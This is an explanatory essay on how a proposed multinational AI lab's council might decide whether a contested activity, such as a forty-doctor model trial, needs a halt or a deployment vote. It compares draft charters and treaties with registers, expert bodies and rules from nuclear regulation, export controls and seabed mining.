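# Deciding whether a contested activity falls under a halt or a deployment vote in a joint AI lab

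## Halt votes, deployment votes and the activities between them

A joint AI lab is a proposed organisation in which several countries would together develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Representatives of the member states would sit on a council and vote on the largest matters, such as whether to stop a line of work or put a finished model into use. No such lab exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, which seven European countries launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), it will be a non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion to start, but its legal body still awaits approval. Operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier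 research lab*.

Other proposals have different purposes. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of countries pool research and pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, to reach the frontier. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, discuss a joint lab as a response to the risks of highly advanced AI.

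A joint AI lab's council will probably require more votes for some decisions than for others, so how an activity is classified can determine whether it goes ahead. Suppose the lab lends a new model to forty doctors in one member country for a trial. The lab's staff may be free to run the trial if it counts as research, but may need the support of two thirds of the council if it counts as a deployment. Members will argue for whichever classification benefits them, so the lab needs a procedure for settling disputes. It can combine a register of declared activities, a technical body that classifies them, a default to the stricter rule during a dispute, and an appeal to the council.

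### Why halting might be easier than deploying

If a council halts a safe project, it loses time and money but can restart the work later. Releasing a dangerous model may be impossible to undo, because the lab cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once outsiders have a copy. A designer who fears the irreversible mistake more will require few votes to halt and many to deploy.

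Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) supports part of this reasoning. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The author thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable during an "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway progress in AI. The author would also accept AGI arriving sooner if its developers gained more control over stopping and starting. Some of the proposed hardware also fits this reasoning. The project's data centres would have kill switches within reach of every founding member's leadership, while decrypting a model's weights would require the agreement of two thirds of those members. The author does not say whether one founder could use a kill switch alone.

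Making the lab easy to halt also carries risks. A minority that can stop the lab can threaten to do so to win unrelated concessions. Rivals outside the lab gain from every pause. Forethought lists falling behind competitors among the risks of an international project, and its case for pausing assumes that the project has at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development. Without that lead, a pause is riskier. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) worry that growing membership could lead to paralysis, and cite Russia's veto in the United Nations as a warning. Together, these worries favour a halt threshold that is low but that no single member can meet alone.

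### The voting rules in two designs

Forethought and the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published *Building CERN for AI*, have produced the two fullest designs for a joint AI lab. Neither design includes a separate halt vote with its own threshold. Both reserve certain decisions for a larger majority or a higher body, so someone has to determine which ones qualify.

Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" takes its name and much of its structure from Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite body. Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting power would depend on equity, of which the US would hold 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and countries that respect the ban on outside frontier training would share 10%. Later investors could buy the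 remaining 23%, but companies among them would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the US would have by itself, while major decisions would need two thirds of the vote. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note lists nine kinds of major decision, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and how to enforce the organisation's agreements.

The note contains two versions of the two-thirds rule. In the summary, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine, so any four founders can block a deployment, however small their holdings. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that rule, even all eight of the smaller founders together cannot block a deployment, since the US could get the 14.7 percentage points it lacks from the other shareholders.

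The treaty version might restrain the US even less. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer, and their non-voting shares didn't count toward the total, the US would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which is enough to deploy a model alone. The summary gives the US 52% of votes, which suggests that this result is unintended, but only the condition about founding members would reliably prevent it.

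Under the draft treaty, an expert committee decides, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI, but nobody has the job of deciding whether a decision is major. The treaty's list of major decisions does not settle the question, because it begins with the word "include" and "deploy" is not defined. Read literally, the treaty would leave a dispute to the council, which could settle it by simple majority because classifying a decision is not on the list. The US could then rule alone that the trial with forty doctors is not a deployment, and approve it alone. The two-thirds rule for major decisions would therefore give little protection, because half the votes would be enough to decide when it applies.

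Stopping work raises the same difficulty. A halt is not on the list of decisions that need two thirds either, so the US could order one alone, and the other members, with at most 48% of the vote, could not order one without US support. But "enforcement" of the organisation's agreements is on the list. The lab must follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for building stronger models. If stopping a training run that breaches the policy counts as enforcement, the stop needs two thirds, which would make halting harder than carrying on. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but a working charter would have to close gaps like this.

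The Centre for Future Generations instead proposes that a Member Representative Board of national politicians govern the lab, with votes partly weighted by investment and perhaps a tie-breaking seat for the European Commission. An advisory board of independent experts would propose "significant" scaling and dissemination decisions, which would need the political board's approval. The executive director's team would handle all day-to-day decisions. The political board's "major" decisions would need a weighted supermajority, whose size the founders would negotiate later.

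Petropoulos and colleagues do not define "significant" or "major", or say whether a significant decision is always a major one. The closest they come is a planned Safety and Security Framework, which would set stricter standards for deployment and security once a model passes certain capability thresholds, for instance in synthetic biology. A charter could use those thresholds to define "significant", but the blueprint does not connect the two. It does give the lab's leadership authority to assign each research programme to an upper or lower security tier after a three-month trial period. Both designs therefore give somebody authority to classify something, but not to decide which kind of vote a decision needs.

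An undefined word also causes different problems in the two systems. Under Forethought's rules, the council votes on a mislabeled decision using the wrong majority threshold. Under the blueprint, the political board may never see the decision, because the executive director's team has treated it as routine.

### The example council

The effect is easier to calculate for a small invented council of nine members, A to I, with 30, 18, 14, 11, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2 votes, 100 in all. A halt needs 34 votes, an ordinary decision 51 and a deployment 67. Each threshold is a share of all 100 votes, so abstentions do not reduce the number needed.

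| Votes in favour | Members in favour | Halt vote (34) | Ordinary decision (51) | Deployment vote (67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | fails | fails | fails |
| 41 | C, E, F, G, H, I | carries | fails | fails |
| 59 | A, B, D | carries | carries | fails |
| 73 | A, B, C, D | carries | carries | carries |

No member can halt work alone. A needs only one partner, though, and any member except I will do.

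Suppose A, B and D, with 59 votes between them, support the trial with the doctors. The trial goes ahead if it is an ordinary decision, but not if it is a deployment. They would have 73 votes if C joined them, enough to win under either label, and 48 without D, too few under either. The label changes the result only when support lies between the two thresholds, here from 51 to 66 votes.

The nine members can form 512 combinations, counting the empty one. Of these, 249 have enough votes for an ordinary decision, but 131 of the 249 do not have enough for a deployment. More than half of the coalitions that could win an ordinary vote therefore depend on how the activity is labelled. These figures do not predict how often disputes would matter, because real states do not combine at random. The band of support in which the label matters is wider where the alternative to a deployment vote is no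 vote at all, as with routine work under the blueprint. Such work in effect has a threshold of zero, so the label matters at any level of support below 67.

A halt takes 34 votes, and 34 votes against a deployment leave at most 66 in favour, which is too few to approve it. Any group that can halt work can therefore also block a deployment. The label still matters, because members that don't support a trial may not be willing to halt it. If the council approved the trial as an ordinary decision, the 41 votes outside A, B and D would be enough to halt it. But C, with 14 of those votes, may decline to support the trial and still not want to stop it, which leaves the others with 27 votes, too few for a halt. The trial then goes ahead if it is an ordinary decision and fails if it is a deployment, even though every member's opinion is the same in both cases. The label determines which side has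 to find votes. A halt also stops a whole class of work, and members that object to one trial may not want to stop every trial like it.

### Three questions of classification

Disputes over class come in three forms, and a procedure that runs them together will send some of them to the wrong people.

Sometimes the council has already voted for a halt, and the dispute is about whether that halt covers a new activity. Suppose it has halted all training runs above 10^27 operations, the size above which members need approval under Forethought's draft treaty. Engineers then plan two runs of 0.6 × 10^27 operations each, with the second continuing from where the first ends. Each run is under the limit, but together they exceed it by a fifth. Whether the halt covers them depends on its wording and purpose, and the answer can matter a great deal if opinion has shifted since the vote. Say A and H passed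 the halt with exactly 34 votes, and H has since changed its mind. If the halt covers the new runs, they cannot start unless the council lifts it. If it does not, A has only 30 votes and cannot impose another.

**Is this activity a deployment?** This dispute is about who will use the model, for what, and under whose control. Petropoulos and colleagues describe three ways for a model to leave the lab: open release, licensing the weights to selected firms, and a service in which the lab runs the model and sells access to it. A charter could count all three as deployments. Forethought's draft treaty has separate entries for deploying a model, releasing its weights and passing intellectual property to a company. Neither document settles the harder case of use by the lab's own staff, which may matter most. The treaty would have members accept oversight of their own large training runs to verify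 that the resulting models cannot meaningfully automate AI research, and a joint lab could use a model to automate that research without the model leaving the lab.

**Is this motion a halt motion?** Proposals before the council also need to be classified, and the low threshold for halts gives sponsors a reason to call their motion one. C, E, F, G, H and I, with 41 votes, might move to cut a project's computing budget by nine tenths, which would effectively stop it. The motion passes if it counts as a halt but fails by ten votes if it counts as an ordinary budget decision. The same members might instead move to halt all training until the lab agrees to build its next data centre in C. That motion is formally a halt, but it is really a bargain over money. The rules also need to settle whether a motion to renew a halt is itself a halt motion. If a halt lasts ninety days and extending it counts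 as another halt, members with 34 votes can keep the work stopped indefinitely. If the extension is an ordinary decision, they must find 17 more votes before the ninety days run out.

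## Keeping a register of declared activities

A register can settle most cases before anyone disputes them. Before starting an activity, a team describes it in writing and states which class it belongs to. If the description is precise and nobody objects, the class stands. If somebody objects, both sides at least have the same description to argue about.

### From plan to entry

The project's leader should make the declaration, since that person knows the plan and can answer for it later. The leader has to make it before the work starts. A lab can enforce this by setting its computers to block any training job, or any new user's access to a model, that doesn't have an entry number.

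Each entry gives the activity's purpose, the model, the computing power and data it will use, who can use the outputs, and when it ends. It also gives the class the team claims, with reasons. Purpose is the least reliable of these fields, because a team can describe almost anything as research. The list of people who can use the outputs is harder to misdescribe, and it is directly relevant to whether the activity is a deployment. The compute figure shows whether an existing halt covers a training run. An end date keeps an entry from becoming permanent permission. A reader can see from the reasons which facts the class depends on, and so which later changes would invalidate it.

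A register office then checks the entry. Its staff should not report to project leaders, who have a motive to claim the less strict class. The staff compare the entry's figures with the team's booking of computing time and the list of people who have access, and they look for related entries that together exceed a limit. If they can't tell which class fits, they pass the entry to the technical body. Otherwise they send it to the council's members, who may still dispute the class.

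Work rarely goes exactly to plan, so the entry also lists the variations the team may make without asking. The team logs each variation as it happens. Any other change needs a new entry before it takes effect.

### A specimen entry

Suppose the lab wants to prepare the model that the forty doctors might later try. It begins with a post-training run (further training of an already trained model to improve it for some use). Suppose also that the lab's rules require an ordinary decision for post-training above 3 × 10^24 operations, and that the council's halt on training above 10^27 operations is in force. The register entry for this run might read as follows.

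| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 014, declared 3 March by the head of the medical team |
| Purpose | Improve answers to questions about drug interactions, for an internal test |
| Model | Model 4, which the lab trained with 6 × 10^26 operations |
| Method | Training on example answers, then reinforcement learning, in which pharmacists' scores steer the model |
| Compute | At most 2 × 10^24 operations, counting failed and repeated attempts |
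| Data | 400,000 questions and answers from one licensed supplier; no patient records |
| Who can use the outputs | Twelve named evaluators on the lab's staff, for testing only |
| Start and end | 10 March to 30 June, when the evaluators lose access |
| Variations allowed | Changes to the learning rate or the order of the data; restarts after a crash; up to 10% more data from the same supplier |
| Class claimed | Routine work, with no council vote |
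| Reasons | Only staff testers use the outputs. The run is below 3 × 10^24 operations, and Model 4's training and this run total 6.02 × 10^26, below the halt's limit |
| Check | Register office, 7 March: figures match the computing booking and access list; no related entries |

The value of the detail shows when the team's plans change.

| Change | Does the entry cover it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
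| After a crash, the team restarts with a lower learning rate and uses 1.7 × 10^24 operations in all | Yes | The team logs the change |
| The team adds 30,000 questions from the same supplier | Yes, as this is 7.5% more data | The team logs the change |
| The run needs 2.3 × 10^24 operations | No, it is 15% over the limit | New entry, probably in the same class |
| The team adds 50,000 patient records | No, the entry rules them out | New entry, with a check on privacy |
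| In July, the team trains the finished model further, with 1.8 × 10^24 operations | No, the end date has passed | New entry; the two runs total 3.8 × 10^24, so the council must take an ordinary decision |
| Engineers elsewhere in the lab use the model to write training code | No, they are not among the twelve evaluators | New entry; somebody may argue that this is a deployment |
| Forty doctors try the model | No, they are outside users | New entry; the class is likely to be disputed |

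An activity can change enough to need a new entry and still belong to the same class. The extra compute and the patient records each require a new entry, but the team can probably declare the work routine again. The cases involving the engineers and the doctors are harder to classify, though neither involves more training. A register of only training runs would therefore miss the activities most likely to cause a dispute over deployment.

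If the allowed variations are too narrow, the team will file a new entry every week and the office will stop reading the entries closely. If they are too broad, an entry will cover almost any run the team later decides on.

### Lists of what is permitted and what is restricted

The register office needs rules to check a claimed class against. The lab can write them as a list of permitted activities, where anything not listed needs approval, or as a list of restricted activities, where only the listed ones do.

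The difference matters most for techniques that nobody had thought of when the list was written. Under a permitted list, even a harmless new technique has to wait, whereas under a restricted list even a dangerous one can go ahead. Engineers will soon complain if a permitted list lacks something they need, but people who benefit from a gap in a restricted list have no reason to mention it. For a lab that fears an irreversible release more than a delay, these differences favour a permitted list for routine work, with everything unlisted going to the register office. If somebody disputes the class of an unlisted activity, the stricter default determines what happens to it.

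The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, has drafted an agreement that combines the two approaches. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. It is not a charter for a joint lab, and its general limits would make the specimen run illegal. But its Article IV, on training, has to separate permitted from forbidden work, as a lab's register does.

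Article IV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sorts training runs first by size. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. Runs below 10^22, which is about a week of computing on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, are allowed without a report or approval unless something forbids them. For runs in between, a government must report to the agreement's technical body before the run starts and provide all the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from the US and China must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only whitelisted techniques.

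The technical body agrees in advance to a set of small modifications that developers may make during a run, and developers report each one when they make it. The "variations allowed" in the specimen entry work the same way. The technical body can also change the compute limits for thirty days without the council's approval.

Article IV also makes exceptions, called carve-outs, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can allow a run above the ban's limit, under supervision. The specimen run uses twenty times the draft's limit for post-training, so it could go ahead only under a carve-out, and its team would want to classify it as medical technology. Someone would then have to decide whether a general model with some extra training on drug interactions counts as medical technology, which is the sort of question the numerical limits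 were meant to avoid.

Another version of MIRI's draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It differs on two points that a joint lab would also have to settle. It requires two thirds of the council to approve carve-outs, whereas Scher and colleagues let the technical body grant them unless a council member vetoes. It also counts the treaty agency's failure to respond to a report within thirty days as approval, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice. This rule stops an overworked office from blocking research by neglect. In a joint lab, it would suit small runs on the permitted list but not anything that might be a deployment, because a missed email could let a deployment go ahead without the 67 votes it needs.

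### When operators classify their own work

A register depends on teams to describe and classify their own work honestly. The European Union's regulation of AI systems and the United States' regulation of nuclear power stations rest on the same assumption.

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems and lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including some in hiring and education. Under Article 6, the provider of a listed system can conclude that it poses no significant risk, perhaps because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before putting the system on the market and show it to national authorities if they ask. Article 49 also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. If an authority suspects that the classification is wrong, Article 80 allows it to evaluate the system and order the provider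 to meet the high-risk rules. Providers that misclassified a system to avoid those rules can be fined.

Amendments in 2026 kept this arrangement but shortened the register entry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", yet it deletes the list of member states where the system was available and the summary of the provider's grounds for deciding that the system was not high-risk. The provider must still name the Article 6 condition it relies on, and the full assessment stays in its files. The changes to Article 6 itself, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), concern the safety components of products and do not affect self-classification.

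Leaving the grounds out of the database saves companies some paperwork, but readers can no longer spot a weak argument without asking for the file. A joint lab would save less this way because it would have far fewer entries than an EU-wide database. Its council members also need to see the reasons to decide whether to dispute a class.

Article 6 of the EU's rules will apply to the listed systems only from 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often providers classify their own systems wrongly or how often authorities notice.

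The American rule has a much longer record. Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the operator of a nuclear plant make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first. The operator starts by screening the change, to see whether it affects anything that matters in the plant's safety analysis report, the document that describes the plant and shows why it is safe. If it does, the operator evaluates the change against eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment, and so the NRC's prior approval, if the change would do any of the following:

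1. make an accident that the report already analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
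7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive fission products;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the report used to establish the plant's design or safety.

A change to the plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, always needs an amendment. For changes made without approval, the operator must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

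Most of the criteria compare the change with what the regulator has already examined, which is easier than judging from scratch whether something is safe. A joint lab could likewise ask whether a change gives the model new users or creates a kind of misuse that earlier tests did not cover. The eighth criterion is the least obvious and may be the most useful, because a team could keep a model in a lower class by replacing the test of its dangerous capabilities with one on which it scores lower. Under a rule like the NRC's, the team would need approval to change the test unless the new one gave essentially the same or more conservative results, or the lab had already approved it for that use.

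### What inspectors missed at San Onofre

The best-documented failure of the American system occurred at San Onofre in California. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in its two reactors there in 2010 and 2011. In its section 50.59 evaluation, the company concluded that the replacement needed no licence amendment beyond some changes to the technical specifications. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation in 2009 and found no problems. In January 2012 one of the new generators leaked a very small amount of radioactivity, and inspections then revealed unexpected tube wear in both reactors' generators. The company permanently closed the plant in 2013.

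Later reviews found that the paperwork was incomplete. According to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), inspectors identified a minor violation. The company had switched computer programs for part of its analysis and treated this as an adjustment to its method when it was a change of method. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found a larger gap in *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). The replacement had changed at least fourteen methods of evaluation that the company's screening did not mention, so nobody had assessed whether those changes needed approval.

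Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight* reported that the inspector general saw "no assurance" that the 2009 inspection had reached the right conclusion. A former NRC regional official told investigators that the company should have applied for an amendment, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. Dapas and colleagues, senior NRC managers, defended the outcome, writing that the follow-up inspections had found the company's conclusion consistent with the rule and that the leak came from a design error nobody had recognised at the time. Section 50.59 determines who must approve a change, while separate rules require the operator to check that the design works.

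Their point about the design error is strong, and it applies to a joint lab. A team cannot declare a hazard it doesn't know about, so a correct class is no evidence that an activity is safe. But their defence does not address the complaint about the fourteen methods. The 2009 inspectors approved an evaluation that left out facts relevant to the class, and those facts emerged only after the leak prompted closer scrutiny.

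The NRC nevertheless kept the rule, and now proposes to loosen it. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July 2026 draft that would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. Operators with an acceptable programme for checking their methods could also make some method changes without the review now required.

### Finding bad entries

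An omission like the one at San Onofre is hard to find by reading the entry, because it may look complete without the missing information. Other faults are easier to detect if the auditor looks for each in the right place.

An entry as vague as "Safety research on Model 4" gives reviewers nothing specific to compare a change with, because it would cover nearly every alteration to the specimen run. San Onofre's safety report had a milder form of this problem. Dapas and colleagues found that it gave little detail about the steam generators' design, because manufacturers generally treat such information as proprietary. An auditor can test for vagueness by removing the claimed class from an entry and giving the entry to two reviewers who work separately. If they assign different classes, or cannot choose one, the entry needs rewriting.

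An entry that was accurate when the team filed it can also be out of date three months later. The auditor finds outdated entries by comparing them with current records of computing use and access. Regular updates help only if somebody reads them. San Onofre's operator had to update its safety report every two years, but the inspector general found that NRC staff did not always review the updates within the ninety days the agency's procedures allowed.

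Splitting is harder to see, because each entry may be accurate by itself. A team that wants 3.8 × 10^24 operations of post-training can declare one run of 2 × 10^24 and another of 1.8 × 10^24, and claim that both are routine work. Article V of MIRI's draft forbids governments from breaking up clusters of chips so that they fall below the size that requires monitoring, but Article IV has no matching rule for training and sets its limits run by run. A joint lab should add together all the training done on the same model over a fixed period, such as a year. An auditor can then sort the register by model and total the figures.

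Changing a plan to avoid a vote can be legitimate. The NRC allows operators to redesign a change so that it no longer needs approval, and Dapas and colleagues see no safety concern in this, since the redesigned change must still meet the criteria. Similarly, a team that drops the forty doctors and tests its model on staff removes the part that made the activity look like a deployment. Splitting a run is different because the team still carries out the whole run.

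The lab needs a random sample to learn how common errors are in the register. NRC inspectors choose which evaluations to examine closely, which is a sensible way to look for problems but cannot give an error rate for the whole system. If the joint lab's register has 400 entries, and an auditor draws 60 at random and finds 3 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, which would mean 20 wrong entries.

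With so small a sample, the true rate could be quite different. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 14%, or about 4 to 56 wrong entries. This is the range of rates under which a result like this would not be too surprising. An auditor checking 60 entries would find 3 or more errors only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.0%, and 3 or fewer about as rarely if it were 13.9%. Even a sample of 60 with no errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. Checking 240 entries and finding 12 wrong would give the same 5% estimate but narrow the interval to about 3% to 9%.

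The auditor should also record how many errors affect the class, because a wrong end date may change nothing, while a missing group of users can turn routine work into a deployment. If only 1 of the 3 errors affected the class, the estimated rate of serious errors would be 1.7%, with an interval from almost zero to 9%. A council that would accept a rate of 1.7% but not 9% would have good reason to pay for a larger sample.

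These figures cover only declared activities. To find undeclared ones, the auditor has to draw a random sample of training jobs and users from the lab's computing and access records, then look for the register entry that covers each one.

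## Classification by a technical body

Members will dispute some entries however carefully the register office checks them, and the office will find others too hard to classify on its own. Both kinds of entry can go to a technical body, a standing group of experts. The lab's charter has to specify who appoints the experts, what information they may see, what test they apply, how soon they must rule, whether they give reasons, and how much weight their rulings have.

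Two of the drafts already described include such a body. In MIRI's draft, a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would administer the limits on AI training and research. The Centre for Future Generations would give its European lab a Scaling and Deployment Board. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, already has a Legal and Technical Commission that reviews each proposed "plan of work" before the Authority's Council decides on it.

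### Appointing the experts

The Seabed Authority's Council elects the Commission from candidates nominated by member states, each of which may nominate only one. *The Authority*, a section of the United Nations Law of the Sea Convention, sets the Commission's size at fifteen members, which the Council can increase, and limits members to two five-year terms. Members need expertise in a field such as mining, oceanology or law, and may not have a financial interest in seabed mining. They must not disclose the miners' secrets, even after leaving the Commission.

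MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives more power to one person, the Director-General. A council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall that person. In the blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues, the Scaling and Deployment Board would consist of independent experts outside the executive director's authority. The lab's political board would appoint them to staggered terms, whose length the blueprint does not specify.

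A joint lab could appoint its experts for a single term of perhaps six years and dismiss them only for misconduct or incapacity. Experts who want a second term have a reason to please the states that vote on reappointment, and experts whom the council can recall have that reason throughout their term.

The majority needed for appointments matters at least as much. Suppose the example council fills the seats by ordinary decision, which takes 51 votes. A, B and D, who hold 59, could appoint only experts who take a narrow view of what counts as a deployment. If those experts then ruled that the trial with the forty doctors was not a deployment, the same three members could approve it without the 67 votes that a deployment needs. Appointments should therefore need 67 votes too, but members with 34 votes could then block every candidate. If sitting experts stay until the council replaces them,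 a minority can't empty the body by blocking candidates, but a minority that likes the current experts could keep them in place.

### What the experts may see

Scher and colleagues are the most specific about access. For a training run large enough to need approval, the technical body's staff could examine all the training data under supervision, at the training site or through a secure system that logs what they open. They could also ask for further documents and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a government did not give them enough access, they could refuse the run, so whoever wants the work to go ahead has a reason not to withhold information.

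Petropoulos and colleagues write that outside experts need enough visibility into the lab's work to give useful advice, and that hiding information without a clear security reason could be grounds for ending a programme. They assign audits to the Scaling and Deployment Board but give it no specific right to records.

In a joint lab, the experts would need to see the register entry and the computing and access records behind it, and to use the model itself. A dispute about deployment also depends on documents unrelated to machine learning. For the trial with the doctors, the most useful document might be the instructions on whether they may act on the model's answers when treating patients.

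### The test they apply

When the Seabed Authority's Commission reviews a plan, it may base its recommendation only on the grounds listed in an annex to the Convention, and it must report fully on them. An expert who thinks seabed mining is a mistake cannot recommend against a plan for that reason. The same limit would suit a joint lab. Its experts should decide whether the trial meets the charter's definition of a deployment, and leave the council to decide whether the trial is a good idea.

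The United States has long used a written test for a similar purpose. The State Department controls exports of military items, and the Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. State's regime is generally stricter. A company unsure which regime covers its product can ask State for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination. Under the current rule, eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, officials consider the product's form, fit, function and performance, along with other information from the applicant, including the history of the product's design and use.

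A civilian product does not move to the stricter list just because a foreign army buys it, according to *Commodity Jurisdiction (CJ) FAQs* (2011) from the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that runs the procedure. A similar test, based only on the item itself and not on who uses it, would work for deciding whether a halt covers a training run, since the computing power and method belong to the run itself. It would fail for deployments, because it would put testing by twelve staff evaluators in the same class as use by forty doctors if the model were the same.

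### A classification office at work

A company first classifies its own product. If it has doubts, it files a form with the State Department, which asks the Defense and Commerce Departments for advice, tries to settle any disagreement, and decides. The National Security Council set time limits for these steps in 1996, after State and Commerce had argued over jurisdiction and Commerce had wrongly classified missile technology that then went to China. *Export Controls* (2002), a study by GAO, Congress's auditor, compared the limits with how long the steps took.

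| Step | Time limit | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Defense and Commerce advise | 35 days, or 45 in extraordinary cases | Median of 69 days for Defense and 81 for Commerce |
| State issues an initial determination | Day 55 | Later than day 75, in the files that recorded one |
| State issues the final determination | Day 95 at the latest | Median of 118 days; 62% of cases over the limit |

GAO's figures cover 802 determinations from October 1997 to May 2001, or about 220 a year. Defense and Commerce gave conflicting advice in 35% of the cases where both advised, and those cases took a median of 51 days longer. Officials in both departments said the requests had low priority because their few staff spent most of their time on export licences. One official ran Defense's side of the procedure.

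Six years later the office was still slow. According to the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' *FAQ CJ*, the median time was 106 days in the first half of 2007, against a goal of 60. The 2011 version of that page kept the goal and reported much shorter times, partly because of electronic filing, but gave no new median. The caseload remains small, at an estimated 300 requests a year according to the State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026). Three staff members handle them, according to the department's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission*. The current rule requires a preliminary response within ten working days but sets no firm date for the final answer. An applicant who has waited 45 days can ask the office to speed up its decision.

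These delays would be serious in an AI lab. The specimen training run in the register lasts 112 days, so a ruling that took the median 118 days would arrive after the run was due to end. Exporters lost business to such delays because State's stricter controls apply until it rules otherwise. One company could not compete for a large contract in China while it waited over a year for State to decide that its product belonged under Commerce's looser regime.

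The 1996 timetable had one rule worth copying. An initial determination by State became final unless Commerce or Defense objected within five days. Officials at both departments told GAO that they treated a case as a priority once they received an initial determination. A joint lab's technical body could issue a draft ruling after, say, ten days, whether or not everyone had commented, and make it final five days later unless somebody raised a new fact.

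### Reasons and dissents

State generally publishes the product's name, maker and description, along with its determination and the date. It does not publish reasons. A company with a similar product can see which list the first one went on, but has to guess which feature put it there.

A joint lab would gain more if its experts published their reasons along with each classification, because its teams will propose variations on the same few activities for years. If the experts explain that a trial is a deployment because doctors may act on the model's answers, the next team knows that a trial on invented patients might be classified differently. If they publish only the classification, that team has to ask again. When the reasons contain secrets, the council's members can receive the full version and the register a shorter one.

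The Seabed Authority's Commission must attach a summary of differing opinions to its recommendation "where necessary". A lab should drop that qualification and always report the vote. Council members deciding whether to challenge a ruling will want to know whether the experts split eight to seven or all agreed. Dissents could appear without names, so that governments cannot easily punish their own nationals for how they voted.

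### How much weight a ruling has

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a Scaling and Deployment Board of experts, which has an advisory role and reports directly to the political board. If the lab's executives treated a release as routine, the experts could warn the political board but could not stop the release.

The Director-General of MIRI's technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it. The body's experts could also order a temporary halt to a training run, or a whole class of runs, without a vote if monitoring showed worrying capabilities. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a way to make decisions quickly while leaving the final decision to the states.

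The draft does not restrict the emergency power to tightening the limits, although its reference to security risks suggests that purpose. It also does not stop the Director-General from reissuing a lapsed change. A lab's charter could fix both gaps in a sentence. The veto is harder to fix because it suits a council of two rivals who must both consent to everything. In the example council, it would let member I, with 2 votes, cancel a ruling that an activity is a deployment.

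At the Seabed Authority, the experts' recommendation changes the vote that a plan needs. Under Article 162(2)(j) of the original Convention, a plan that the Commission recommended passed automatically unless a Council member objected in writing within 14 days, alleging a specific breach of the requirements. An objection led to conciliation. If that failed, the plan still passed unless the Council rejected it by consensus, excluding the state that had applied or sponsored the applicant. In a Council of 36, a recommended plan with one sponsor therefore needed only one of the other 35 members to oppose rejection. A plan without a recommendation needed three quarters of the votes, or 27 if every member voted.

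The *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (1994), printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities, replaced that rule. The Council can now reject a recommended plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of four "chambers", or groups of members. If it does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan passes. A plan without a recommendation passes only if two thirds vote in favour and no chamber has a majority against it.

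| | To reject a recommended plan | To approve a plan without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 Convention | Consensus, not counting the applicant's or sponsor's state | 27 of 36 votes |
| 1994 Agreement | 24 of 36 votes, with a majority in every chamber | 24 of 36 votes, with no chamber's majority opposed |

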